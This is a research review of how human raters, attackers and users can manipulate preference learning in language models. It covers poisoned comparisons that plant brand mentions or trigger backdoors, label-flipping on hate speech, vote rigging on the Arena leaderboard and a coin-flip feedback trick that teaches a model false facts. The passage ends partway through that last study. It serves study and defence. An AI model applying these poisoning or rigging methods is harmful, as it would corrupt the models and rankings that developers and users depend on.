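| First rater's utility under the false weights (1, −1) | 0 | ¾ |
| Total after the lie | ½ | ¾ |

With honest reports, the method chooses the balanced answer. If the first rater pretends to dislike friendliness as much as they like detail, the method switches to the technical answer. The first rater's true utility rises from ½ to ¾, and the other rater's falls from ½ to 0. The first rater could instead get the same result by claiming to care more than twice as much about detail as they really do.

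The learner infers a rater's weights from how often the rater chooses one output over another, assuming that people choose more consistently when they care more. With the true weights, the first rater would choose the technical answer over the balanced one 56 percent of the time, so to convey the false weights they have to choose it 68 percent of the time. To fake a dislike of friendliness, they also have to choose the less friendly of two equally detailed answers more than half the time, even though they are indifferent between them.

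Raters can also exploit a rule that protects the worst-off rater. MaxMin-RLHF, proposed by Chakraborty and colleagues in 2024, chooses the policy whose least satisfied rater is as satisfied as possible. Kleine Buening and colleagues keep the two answers and the first rater but give the second rater weights of (½, ½). If both raters are honest, each gets ½ from the balanced answer. The technical answer would give the second rater only ⅜, so the method chooses the balanced one. If the first rater instead reports (1, −1), the balanced answer appears to be worth nothing to them. The method then protects them by choosing the technical answer, which raises their true utility from ½ to ¾.

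### How one rater can ruin the result for everyone else

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that under Pessimistic Social Welfare, a single strategic rater can in the worst case reduce social welfare almost to zero, however many honest raters there are.

To see how, suppose ten raters care only about accuracy, each with a weight of 1. An eleventh rater cares only about mentions of a certain brand, also with a weight of 1. Nobody cares whether an answer uses bullet points. The learner chooses between two answers:

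- The accurate answer scores 0.9999 for accuracy and 0 for everything else.
- The bulleted answer scores 0 for accuracy, 0.01 for brand mentions and 0.99995 for bullet points.

The accurate answer has a true total utility of 9.999, and the bulleted one has 0.01. With honest reports, the method therefore chooses the accurate answer, which is worth nothing to the eleventh rater. Now suppose the eleventh rater claims to care only about bullet points, with a weight of 10. The reported total for the bulleted answer rises to 9.9995, just enough to win. The ten honest raters then get no utility, and the eleventh rater gains 0.01.

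The lie works because no rater cares about bullet points, so no honest report counts against them. The liar must also exaggerate greatly. The construction caps the weight each rater can report, and the ten honest raters' weights add up to only that cap, so the liar can match their total alone. If the cap were 1, the lie would add only 0.99995 to the bulleted answer, and the accurate answer would still win. The example also assumes that the learner has unlimited data from every rater.

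Such a cap would not stop every lie, and a theorem from voting theory severely limits what any strategyproof rule can achieve. But the example shows that the damage depends on how much weight one person can claim.

### Following a rater drawn at random

Pooling the choices limits what one person can claim. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, August 2026) describes that limit exactly. In the paper's model, a query is a prompt with two possible outputs. The deployed model chooses between them at random, with the probabilities that the Bradley-Terry formula gives for their scores, so it sometimes chooses the output with the lower score.

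If queries in deployment have the same distribution as queries in training, a model trained with pooled RLHF provably gives every person the same expected utility as a simple lottery. For each query, the lottery draws one of the raters who labelled it, with probability proportional to their share of the labels, and follows that rater's choice.

The reason is similar to the one behind the Borda result. Fitting the model makes its predicted choices match the raters' choices on average, with each query weighted by the difference in features between its two outputs. Wojtowicz and colleagues assume that utilities are weighted sums of the same features, so everyone's expected utility matches too. The model may still differ from the lottery on individual queries.

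If raters always choose the output they prefer, pooled RLHF is strategyproof for the same reason as the random dictatorship that Meir and colleagues recommended for yes-or-no labels: a false choice can only hurt the rater who is drawn. If each rater also has the same share of the labels on every query, pooled RLHF is itself a random dictatorship.

If raters are noisy and choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, a rater whose true utilities for two outputs differ by 1 chooses the one they prefer 73 percent of the time. If they behave as if the difference were 3, they choose it 95 percent of the time, so they do better whenever the lottery draws them. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a rater always gains by exaggerating further, whatever the others report.

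The rater's share of the labels limits the gain. For a rater with 1 percent of them, reporting a difference of 1 as 3 raises the chance of getting the preferred output by about 0.2 percentage points. In one dataset that Wojtowicz and colleagues analyse, which has 2,387 raters, a rater with an equal share of the labels could gain at most about 0.01 percentage points by exaggerating a difference of 1. Raters who already have strong preferences have even less to gain.

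It is debatable whether this exaggeration is a lie. Its extreme form is to choose the output one really prefers every time, with no random slips, and in this model no other report does better when data are pooled. Most people would call that honest and careful rating. It counts as misreporting here because, in the model, a rater's hesitation indicates how strongly they feel. Kleine Buening and colleagues likewise define honesty by a rater's choice probabilities, to separate manipulation from the correction of random slips.

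When the learner fits a separate reward function for each rater, a rater whose answers are perfectly consistent appears to have very large weights and can outweigh many others. Pooling the data limits each rater's influence to their share of the labels.

### Choosing the best output or drawing at random

The Borda result and the lottery result both concern a Bradley-Terry model fitted to pooled choices, yet raters whose honest choices always follow their preferences can gain by lying under Borda count but not under the lottery. The explanation inferred here from the two theorems is that the outcome depends on whether the policy always produces the output with the highest score or draws outputs at random according to their scores.

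In the example with five raters, the two liars choose C over A, which lowers A's score and raises C's. If the policy always produces the top-scored answer, they get B and never have to accept C. If the policy is instead given random pairs of answers and chooses from each pair with the probabilities set by the Bradley-Terry formula, it will sometimes produce C.

Standard RLHF falls between these cases because it penalizes straying from the starting behaviour. In the ideal solution, an output's probability is its starting probability multiplied by $e^{s/\beta}$ and rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Here $s$ is the output's score and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. The table gives the probability of each answer if all three start out equally likely.

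| How the policy chooses | Honest reports | After the lie |
|---|---|---|
| Always the top score | A 100%, B 0%, C 0% | A 0%, B 100%, C 0% |
| Weak penalty (β = ¼) | A 84%, B 16%, C 0% | A 23%, B 77%, C under 1% |
| Stronger penalty (β = 1) | A 60%, B 40%, C 0% | A 38%, B 51%, C 11% |
| Draws from random pairs | A 53%, B 47%, C 0% | A 40%, B 47%, C 13% |

With draws from random pairs, the lie doesn't make B any more likely. It only shifts some probability from A to C, which the liars like least, so it leaves them worse off. With the stronger penalty, B and C both become more likely, so the lie helps the liars only if they prefer B to A by at least roughly as much as they prefer A to C. With the weak penalty, C almost never appears, and the liars gain nearly as much as they do when the policy always picks the option with the top score.

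The lottery result also requires the same mix of queries in training and deployment. Suppose the raters compare all three pairs, but the deployed model only chooses between A and B. The lie then raises the chance of B from 40 to 58 percent, even though the model draws at random. Promoting C again does the liars no harm, because the model never has the option of choosing it.

### What a real rater lacks

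The raters in these examples know a lot about each other. Burying A helps B only if B is the runner-up and C is far behind. Suppose that two of the other three raters rank A over C over B, and the third ranks C over A over B. If the two who prefer B are honest, A wins with 7 points to 4 for each of the others. If they bury A as before, their least favorite answer, C, wins with 6 points to 5 for A and 4 for B. A paid rater who sees one pair at a time has little idea which situation they are in. Exaggerating a true preference in pooled data doesn't require this knowledge, so it is easier to do, but it is also less harmful.

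Raters also seldom choose what they compare. The liars can bury A only if the developer shows them A beside a weaker answer, and the tenth rater in the example with eleven answers needs nine such pairs. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that each rater receives a fixed set of pairs. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026), a review of learned voting rules and related methods, points out that contributors who supply comparisons can influence the result by choosing which ones to supply as well as by how they label them. It lists as an open problem how to design sampling, incentives and aggregation to resist such steering.

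A language model can also produce so many different answers that a rater may never see the same one twice. An and Du describe this as a difference from ordinary elections, along with the model changing while developers collect the data. A rater who wants to steer the model has to target a kind of answer, such as answers that favour one political party, and rely on the reward model to generalise from the rater's false choices.

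A single rater has little influence, mainly because they supply a small share of the data. If 2,387 raters all judge the same pairs, one of them can change an output's share of wins by at most 0.04 percentage points. Under Borda count, a change that small affects the winner only when the top two outputs are nearly tied.

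## How far false preferences move a language model

One rater among thousands can do little, but a group of raters, or one person with access to the dataset, could supply several percent of the comparisons. Researchers measure the effect with poisoning experiments. They choose a target, corrupt part of a preference dataset, train a language model on it and compare the result with a model trained on clean data.

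Supplying a few percent of the comparisons may not take much work. One percent of 50,000 comparisons is 500, which would take 25 hours to rate at an assumed three minutes each.

### Early experiments

In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) tried to make FLAN-T5 XXL, a language model with 11 billion parameters, mention a chosen name, such as Coca-Cola or Pfizer, in a good or bad light. They added false comparisons to two public datasets. Stanford Human Preferences, which infers preferences from Reddit votes, received 3,500 extra pairs (1 percent). The helpfulness portion of HH-RLHF, a collection of human judgements between chatbot answers, received 2,000 (4.6 percent). In each of three training rounds, the language model produced 32 answers to every prompt, and the researchers trained it further on the answer that the reward model scored highest, a method called best-of-N.

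Baumgärtner and colleagues ran 24 attacks, one for each combination of six names, two sentiments and two datasets. They counted an attack as successful if the intended mentions increased from round to round and finally appeared in at least 10 percent of answers. Eighteen attacks succeeded. Praise was easier to plant than criticism. In ten of the twelve attempts at praise, the model included the name in at least 95 percent of its answers, while five of the twelve attempts at criticism ended at 3 percent or less.

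People would soon notice a chatbot that brings up Pfizer in every answer, but the usual test of a reward model would have missed the poisoning. On clean HH-RLHF comparisons, the poisoned reward models were right 71.8 percent of the time, the same as the unpoisoned one.

These attackers could do more than a rater can. They used another language model to write the favoured answers, and they added those answers to the data used to train the target model to respond, before any reward model scored it. When Baumgärtner and colleagues had a clean reward model choose among the poisoned model's answers, it seldom chose a planted one until planted answers made up the majority. They therefore recommend taking the data for this initial training and the data for the reward model from different sources.

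In *On the Exploitability of Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Wang, Wu and colleagues only flipped labels, which is closer to what a rater could do. They trained LLaMA-7B on the safety labels of PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of about 330,000 comparisons, and tried to make its answers longer. Flipping 5 percent of the labels raised the average answer length from 63 to 86 tokens (words or pieces of words). The poisoned model gave a longer answer than the clean one to 73 percent of prompts.

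Much of this effect came from carefully choosing which labels to flip. Every flipped label came from a comparison that the longer answer had lost. When Wang and colleagues chose at random among those comparisons, the average answer had 74 tokens and was longer on only 57 percent of prompts. Random selection also did more visible damage, raising harmful answers from 7.4 to 13.7 percent, compared with 9.9 percent under careful selection. Careful selection needed a reward model trained on clean data, which they concede an attacker would find hard to get. Neither method worked with 1 percent of labels flipped, and careful selection needed at least 3 percent. Five percent of 330,000 comparisons is 16,500, or 825 hours of rating.

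The effect also varies greatly between models. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) tested 21 models with up to 14 billion parameters, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains without a separate reward model. They corrupted 3 percent of HH-RLHF so that the chosen answers mentioned Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration whenever the prompt contained a trigger phrase. Averaged over the four targets, the trigger raised the rate of mentions by less than 1 percentage point in Yi-1.5-9b and by 82 points in Qwen-1.5-14b. In Llama-2-7b, it raised the rate by 96 points for Trump but only 4 points for Tesla. Larger models were more vulnerable in some families and less so in others.

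Fu and colleagues also reversed preferences in 5 percent of another dataset, UltraFeedback, to make answers worse in one respect when the trigger appeared. Helpfulness scores fell by 21 to 58 percent, depending on the model, while honesty scores fell by at most 12 percent.

### Flipping labels on one topic

A developer may also lose control of its data after the raters have finished. Entezami and Naseh (2025), in *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms*, imagine a customer who wants a model that produces less hate speech and gives a preference dataset to an outside platform for training. The platform uses a classifier to find the comparisons that involve hate speech, reverses the preference in some of them and leaves the rest of the data unchanged.

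The researchers used a dataset of 6,192 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a quarter of which involved hate speech. They flipped the labels on 25 to 100 percent of that quarter, or about 6 to 25 percent of the dataset. The accuracy of a reward model built on DistilBERT, a small language model, fell from 65.7 percent to 63.7 percent when they flipped a quarter of the targeted labels, and to 59.1 percent when they flipped all of them. A customer who checked only overall accuracy might attribute the 2-point drop to chance.

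Entezami and Naseh then trained three sizes of GPT-2 against the corrupted reward models. A clean reward model generally gave the resulting answers lower scores, even when only a quarter of the targeted labels were false. The study is recent, but its models are old and small, with fewer than a billion parameters each, and no people judged the answers. It is better evidence that an average can obscure corruption on one topic than of how a current chatbot would behave.

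### Share or absolute number

Collecting more honest data protects against false comparisons if their effect depends on their share of the dataset, but not if it depends on their number.

Fu and colleagues varied the corrupted share of the data from 0.01 to 5 percent and found that the logarithm of the mention rate rose roughly in a straight line. In their fit for Llama-3-8b and Tesla, each additional percentage point of corrupted data multiplies the rate by about four. The fit predicts that Tesla appears in about 0.25 percent of answers when 1 percent of the data is corrupt, and in about 4.5 percent when 3 percent is. This suggests that a minimal amount of poisoned data does not have a substantial impact, contrary to their conclusion. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the share of corrupted examples from that of their number, because the dataset stayed the same size and the two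 rose together.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, did separate them, though for ordinary training text rather than preferences. They trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving larger models more text. Some documents contained a trigger followed by gibberish, and an attack succeeded if the finished model produced gibberish after the trigger.

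At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough, but 100 were not. Those 250 made up 0.0035 percent of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016 percent of the largest model's. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that came with a trigger, the number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than the amount of clean data.

There is good reason to doubt that ratings work this way. If they did, 250 false comparisons, or 12.5 hours of work, might be enough for a dataset of any size. A trigger hardly ever occurs in clean data, so clean data contains almost nothing that contradicts what the poisoned examples teach. In the fine-tuning experiment, Souly and colleagues matched every poisoned example with one refusal of a harmful request, and the clean data they varied consisted of harmless instructions. However, a rater who wants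 to change the answers to ordinary questions has to compete with honest ratings of the same questions.

In the Bradley-Terry model, the effect of false ratings depends on their share of the relevant comparisons. Suppose 1,000 of 50,000 comparisons set a balanced answer against a partisan one, and honest raters choose the balanced answer 73 percent of the time. The balanced answer's fitted score is then about 1 higher than the partisan one's. If a group supplies 500 of those 1,000 ratings and always chooses the partisan answer, the balanced answer wins only 36.5 percent of the time and its score is 0.55 lower. If the dataset were twenty times larger, with the same mix of topics, the same 500 false ratings would leave the balanced answer winning 71 percent of the time, with a score 0.90 higher.

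In this example, the number of false ratings needed grows in proportion to the number of honest ratings on that topic, and the other 49,000 comparisons don't matter. False ratings that make up one percent of a dataset can therefore have little effect or control the result, depending on how many other people rated the same kind of answer. Real reward models also generalize from one topic to another, so the division between topics is less sharp than in this example. A direct test would vary the amount of clean data while holding the number of false comparisons fixed, which none of these preference experiments did.

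### Honest raters and biased outputs

A preference dataset can be biased even if none of its choices are false. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) studies comparisons in which the better answer also has an unwanted trait. A rater who picks that answer for its quality also picks the trait, and the label doesn't record the reason for the choice.

The party shaping the data here is the model itself, because developers usually have raters compare the outputs of the model they are training. It has no outside stake and need not be trying to influence anything. Hahm and colleagues built the link between trait and quality on purpose:

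1. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B so that, when a prompt contained a common phrase, it gave a good answer containing the word "AI" about half the time and a poor answer without the word otherwise.
2. They drew four answers to each of 5,120 prompts from HH-RLHF. GPT-4.1, standing in for human raters, ranked them by helpfulness and harmlessness.
3. They paired the best answer with the worst for each prompt, and trained on those pairs.

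In 41 percent of the pairs, only the winning answer contained the word "AI", and in 0.12 percent only the losing one did. In a survey with human raters, the figures were 36 and 1.3 percent. When GPT-4.1 compared two similar answers, it chose the one without "AI" 79 percent of the time, so it did not favor the word itself. But the reward model trained on its rankings gave the higher score to the answer with "AI" in 77 percent of such pairs.

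Further training then amplified the bias. The share of the model's answers that contained the word rose from 19 to 100 percent under DPO, and also under PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. When Hahm and colleagues instead used the reward model to pick the best of 16 answers, without training the model further, the share rose from 20 to 60 percent. Picking the best of several answers also amplified all nine other traits they tried, including sexism, promotion of Nike and a tendency towards self-preservation.

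How much selection amplifies the bias depends on how much better the biased answers are. When they were only slightly better, best-of-16 selection raised the bias from 11 to 33 percent, and when they were about as good as the others, the bias did not rise. Clean data for the reward model didn't solve the problem. Four outside reward models still amplified the bias because the better answers contained the word "AI", even though these models scored answers without it higher in matched pairs.

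To isolate the effect of the dataset, Hahm and colleagues used it to train two models without the built-in link. The bias rose from 10 to 21 percent in Qwen3-4B and from 11 to 15 percent in Llama-3.2-3B. These increases are much smaller than in the main result, so most of the amplification there probably depended on the habits engineered into the model. They leave open whether such a link arises in ordinary training. If it does, a strategyproof rule would not help, since every rater could already be honest.

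Removing the bias usually lowered quality. Two reward models designed to ignore irrelevant features held the bias to 59 and 67 percent under PPO, but the resulting answers beat the starting model's only 64 and 70 percent of the time. With a third, the bias reached 100 percent, but the answers won more than 90 percent of the time. Collecting new comparisons from the improved model suppressed the bias by the fifth round, because by then both answers in most new pairs contained the word and it no longer distinguished winners from losers. Quality also improved more slowly in that round.

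### What a self-interested rater could achieve

Most of these results are closer to an upper bound on a rater's influence than to an estimate of it, because the attackers could choose which comparisons to corrupt and raters rarely can.

In the example with 50,000 comparisons, a rater who is given 500 of them at random will see about 10 on the chosen topic. If the rater answers all 10 falsely, the balanced answer's lead falls from about 1 to 0.96. To supply half of the topic's ratings, a group would have to rate about 25,000 comparisons, which would take 1,250 hours instead of the 25 needed if it could rate only that topic. Users who vote on chatbot answers to their own prompts are less restricted because they can choose the topic.

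The attackers also aimed every false label at one target. Raters with different interests will often push the model in different directions. Even raters who agreed on a target would still have to recognise the right comparisons and label them consistently.

The effect may also depend on what else a developer does. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor (a hidden response to a trigger), at a rate that depended on how they had introduced it. A developer may also filter its data or train on several sources. But filtering may not catch false data. Baumgärtner and colleagues considered their planted answers hard to detect because they were so similar to genuine ones.

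An attacker may, however, need fewer false preferences than these experiments used. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) gives a method for replacing a poisoned dataset with one that yields the same reward function from fewer flipped labels, so a published share of 3 or 5 percent may be more than the attack needed. A rater may also want a much smaller change than these attackers did. Someone who hopes to make political answers slightly friendlier to one party could be satisfied with a change too small to count as a success in *Best-of-Venom*.

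### Training on labels that may be false

Many methods for handling bad preference labels assume that the errors are random. Suppose every label has the same chance $\varepsilon$ of being flipped. An answer that should win a share $p$ of comparisons will instead win

$$p' = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p),$$

and a learner that knows $\varepsilon$ can recover $p = (p'-\varepsilon)/(1-2\varepsilon)$. With an error rate of 10 percent, a true share of 73 percent appears as 68.4 percent, and the formula turns it back into 73.

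The same correction can increase the error caused by a coordinated lie. In the example where a group supplied half of the topic's ratings, the balanced answer's share fell to 36.5 percent. A learner that corrected for 10 percent random error would lower it to 33 percent, further from the truth.

Fu and colleagues found that rDPO, a variant of DPO designed for noisy labels, gave little protection against their attack. The attack lowered the targeted scores on HH-RLHF by an average of 28.6 percent under rDPO, compared with 30.0 percent under standard DPO. The drop was smallest under IPO, another variant, at 22.7 percent, perhaps because IPO is less prone to overfitting.

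In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) estimate the chance of a flipped label separately for each comparison, rather than assuming that all labels are equally unreliable. The estimate uses features related to how people make the judgement. This suits mistakes that follow a pattern, such as confusion over two nearly equal answers. Strategic lies can follow a pattern too, but the method would have to distinguish them from sincere preferences that also follow one.

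In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) limit the harm that any $K$ flips could do, without trying to find the false labels. They assume that the policy is log-linear, meaning that it scores each output by a weighted sum of fixed features. Let $v$ be the features of the chosen output minus those of the rejected one, $\beta$ the strength of the penalty for straying from the starting policy, and $\sigma$ the probability that the current policy assigns to the recorded choice.

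1. Under DPO, the gradient from this comparison, which determines how it changes the weights, is $\beta(\sigma-1)v$.
2. Flipping the label turns $v$ into $-v$ and $\sigma$ into $1-\sigma$, so the gradient becomes $\beta\sigma v$.
3. The difference is $\beta v$, which doesn't depend on the current weights or on which label is the true one.

The learner can therefore calculate before training how much damage each flip would do. Yang and colleagues remove the $K$ comparisons whose flips would do the most damage and train on the rest. If $\delta$ is the most damage that flipping any one of the remaining $N-K$ comparisons could do, $K$ flips can shift their average gradient by at most $K\delta/(N-K)$. A softer version keeps all the comparisons but gives the risky ones less weight.

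Even if nobody has lied, this method discards data. With 50,000 comparisons and a cap of 500 flips, it removes the 500 pairs whose outputs differ most, and these may be especially informative. The developer also has to know an upper limit on the number of false labels, and the formal guarantee doesn't cover ordinary language models, which are not log-linear. Yang and colleagues report only preliminary experiments with small models that are not log-linear. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) uses the same property of log-linear DPO to certify, for some datasets, that no set of $K$ flips can achieve a given target.

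Developers can also use a model's predictions to override raters' labels. *RLTHF* (2025) reports a test in which the researchers flipped every label that differed from their model's prediction, 25 percent of the labels in HH-RLHF. A policy trained on the original labels beat its version before preference training 51.0 percent of the time, and one trained on the flipped labels beat it 55.7 percent. On a dataset of summaries, flipping 20 percent of the labels raised the win rate from 59.4 to 60.2 percent. The researchers infer that flipping corrected more labels than it made wrong.

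If so, a public dataset can contain far more ordinary error than the few percent that attackers add, and some filtering will remove both. But a rater with an honest minority opinion also disagrees with the model. Overruling that rater removes their influence on the policy and, if they realise this, gives them a reason to report what the model predicts.

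## Votes from anonymous users and public leaderboards

Language models can learn from the preferences of the public as well as those of paid raters. Chatbot users can mark an answer with a thumbs up or down, and ChatGPT occasionally shows users two answers to the same question so they can pick the better one. Some websites collect such votes from the public to rank competing models, and developers can later train on them.

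A company that employs raters can include test questions with known answers, ask raters to judge the same pair twice, and stop paying those who do badly. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, explain why these checks don't suit ordinary users. Users write their own prompts, so the company has no known answers to check their judgements against. It also can't require them to repeat a judgement, and it has no wages to withhold. The advantage of asking users is that they know best what they wanted from the answer.

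Anonymous voters can have a larger outside stake in the results than paid raters do. The main example is Arena, a leaderboard that researchers at UC Berkeley launched as Chatbot Arena. According to *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026), such rankings influence which models people use, how much publicity and funding a developer gets, and ultimately its revenue. A developer therefore has a commercial reason to want votes for its own model, whether or not they are sincere.

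### From votes to a rating

An Arena user types a prompt and gets answers from two unnamed models. The user votes for one answer or declares a tie, and the site then reveals the models' names. Arena fits the Bradley-Terry model to all the votes, much as a developer fits a reward model, except that each language model gets a single score. It then rescales the scores to match chess ratings, so a gap of 1 becomes about 174 points. A model rated 100 points above another should win 64 percent of their comparisons.

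Because the ranking is fitted to all the votes together, a vote can change the order of two models even if one of them wasn't in the comparison. Suppose each pair among models A, B and C has been compared 100 times. B has beaten A by 52 to 48, and both have beaten C by 70 to 30, so B ranks first. Five false votes for A over B would put A first. Six false votes for C over B would also put A first, because they would lower B's estimated strength.

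### How many votes it takes

Someone rigging a leaderboard first has to work out which model wrote which answer. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers on the words in each model's answers. With well-chosen prompts, the classifiers could tell a target model from the others with more than 95 percent accuracy. Asking "Who are you?" also tends to work, but Arena discards votes when an answer names its model. A developer promoting its own model can identify it more easily, because it can log everything the model writes or add a hidden watermark.

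Huang, Nasr and colleagues added false votes to a copy of Arena's records, which held about 1.7 million real votes. Their simulated attacker voted only after recognising the target model.

| Target model | Change in rank | False votes | Prompts submitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (experimental) | 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
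| LLaMA-13B | 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The attacker needs far more prompts than votes because any one model appears in fewer than 2 percent of comparisons. At a minute per prompt, one person would need more than 3,400 hours to move Claude from fifth place to first, so a serious attempt would require bots or many helpers.

Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) describe a way to reduce this waste in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*. Their attacker votes on every pair, identifying both models and choosing the vote that most improves the target's rating relative to the model one place above it. In a simulation with 129 models, 20,000 votes raised the target from 92nd place to 82nd. Voting only on the target's own comparisons raised it to 87th with the same number of prompts. With 50,000 prompts, the target reached 70th when the attacker voted on every pair and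 79th with the narrower strategy. Voting on every pair raised the target five places even when it never appeared in a new comparison. When the attacker could not identify the models in half of the comparisons, the gain fell from ten places to four.

Fleisig and colleagues found a simpler strategy, which requires the attacker to recognise only the target model. The attacker votes for the target when it appears and otherwise for the worse answer. On a public set of about 100,000 Arena votes covering 55 models, adding up to 10,000 such votes raised some models by 15 places. Raising a model by two or three places typically took fewer than 2,000 votes.

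The number of votes needed grows roughly in proportion to the size of the leaderboard. Arena's main text leaderboard now has more than 5 million votes, so 2 percent of the total would be more than 100,000. Its code and search leaderboards are much smaller, and Fleisig and colleagues expect their results to apply more directly to them.

All three studies used copies of past votes and did not alter the live rankings. Huang, Nasr and colleagues include a note from Arena's operators, who said they knew of no attempt to manipulate the leaderboard. The simulations therefore show what a determined group could do if it got past the site's defences, but they are not evidence that anyone has done it.

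### Making rigging expensive

Huang, Nasr and colleagues worked with Arena on defences and wrote the cost of an attack as

$$\text{cost} = \left\lceil \frac{N}{m} \right\rceil c_{\text{account}} + N\,c_{\text{action}} + c_{\text{detector}}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of actions (prompts and votes) the attacker submits, $m$ is the number each account can submit before the site blocks it, and the three $c$ terms are the costs of an account, an action and building the classifier. Without defences, the attacker needs only one account and each action costs almost nothing, so the total is about $440, the cost of the classifier.

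Requiring people to log in makes accounts more expensive, and rate limits force an attacker to obtain more of them. With a limit of 100 prompts per account, an attacker would need 2,060 accounts to move a model from fifth place to first. A CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to stop bots, adds a cost to every action. Arena already had bot detection and rate limits, and was adding logins and CAPTCHAs when Huang, Nasr and colleagues published their results.

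The site could also refuse repeated prompts, so that the attacker has to train a classifier for each new one. Huang, Nasr and colleagues estimate that this would cost about $2.20 per prompt, or roughly $450,000 for 206,000 prompts. But the cost could be much lower, because Min and colleagues built a classifier that also worked on prompts it had not seen in training. In tests on the real site with prompts from two sources, it identified between 22 and 30 of each set of 30 new answers from three models.

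Looking for unusual voting patterns helps mainly against careless attackers. Min and colleagues prevented 80 percent of the gain from one strategy by suspending users who abstained 100 times in a row. An attacker can avoid suspension by casting ordinary votes when the target is absent, using the public ranking to guess what an ordinary user would choose. Huang, Nasr and colleagues suggest publishing slightly false ratings so that the site can detect anyone who votes according to them. However, adding more noise makes the ranking less useful to everyone else.

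Another option is to ignore surprising votes. Min and colleagues discarded every vote for a model that had less than a 30 percent chance of winning. The target still gained six places, compared with ten without the filter. A filter like this also discards honest votes when a weaker model gives the better answer.

### Gaining rank from honest votes

A user can promote a model without casting a false vote, by choosing prompts that suit it and then voting sincerely. Fleisig and colleagues simulated this by adding real comparisons in the language where a model did best. Reka Core rose from 33rd place to 18th with prompts in Hungarian, and Llama 3.1 8B rose from 38th to 23rd with prompts in Croatian. A site could notice a sudden increase in Croatian prompts, but choosing prompts by a mix of traits such as creativity and mathematics worked almost as well, with gains of up to 14 places.

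A developer can also change the ranking by adding copies of other models. Suppose models A and B each win half of their comparisons with each other. A beats C 80 percent of the time and D 70 percent, while B beats C 70 percent and D 80 percent. If every pair meets equally often, A and B are tied, but adding a second copy of C moves A ahead. This also follows from the link between the Bradley-Terry model and Borda count. In Fleisig and colleagues' simulations, adding ten copies of the model that helped most raised one target from 19th to 4th, though most gains were between one and seven places. Combining copies with chosen prompts raised one model by 45 places, but only nine of the 55 models gained more than ten.

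Strategyproofness in the usual sense would not prevent either tactic, because it concerns only what people report about a fixed set of questions and options. Fleisig and colleagues suggest giving each group of similar prompts equal weight. They also suggest counteracting copies by giving more weight to wins by highly ranked models. This cut the largest gain from 15 places to 8 but slightly raised the average gain.

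The most prominent dispute about Arena also involves votes that were cast honestly. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about 2 million comparisons and found that Arena had let a few developers test several versions of a model privately and publish only the result they preferred. The paper reports 27 private versions from Meta in the month before Llama 4's release.

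Choosing the best of several scores exaggerates a model's quality even if every voter is sincere. If 27 versions are equally good and each measured rating has a standard error of about 10 points, the highest rating will on average be about 20 points too high. In practice some versions are better than others, so part of the gain from choosing is real. Fresh votes on the released model would remove the part due to luck.

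The version of a model that people vote on may also differ from the one they can use. According to a press report, *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, a version of Meta's Maverick model "optimized for conversationality" reached second place on Arena, but users had access to a different version.

Private testing and frequent appearances also give a developer more data. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google had received 19.2 percent of all Arena data and OpenAI 20.4 percent, while 83 models with publicly available weights had together received 29.7 percent. To see how much this data might help, they increased its share of a model's training mix from zero to 70 percent. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. Singh and colleagues take this as a sign that developers can overfit to Arena,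 though the gain may partly reflect that the model serves the kind of people who use the site better.

Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which submits models to Arena, and they disclose that they began the study after a Cohere model seemed to appear too rarely. They asked Arena to forbid developers from withdrawing scores, to limit each developer to a few private versions at once, such as three, and to apply the same rules to all developers when choosing which models to show or remove.

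In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena said that it planned improvements but disputed some of the claims. It said that it shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, to give users a better experience. It confirmed that it had helped Meta with testing before release and said it had done the same for many other developers. In 2026, Fleisig and colleagues still described the extent of the problem as debated. They also knew of no protection on existing leaderboards against either chosen prompts or added copies, so treating developers impartially would not by itself make the rankings secure.

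### When one user's votes train the model

Unlike a leaderboard vote, which changes a model's rating, a thumbs up can change the model itself. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether a single user could exploit this to teach a model something false. Their attacker can write prompts and rate answers but, unlike the attackers in most experiments on corrupted preference datasets, can't write the answers.

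The attacker gets around this by asking the model to flip a coin. In one example, the attacker tells the model to say that a "wag" is an African animal that likes apples if the coin lands heads, and that no such species exists if it lands tails. The attacker then gives a thumbs up to the false answer and a thumbs down to the true one. The coin flip makes the model give both answers fairly often. If the model never gave the false answer, the attacker could not reward that answer, and if the model always gave it, training would have little left to change. GPT-5 followed such instructions too, giving the false answer 43 percent of the time.

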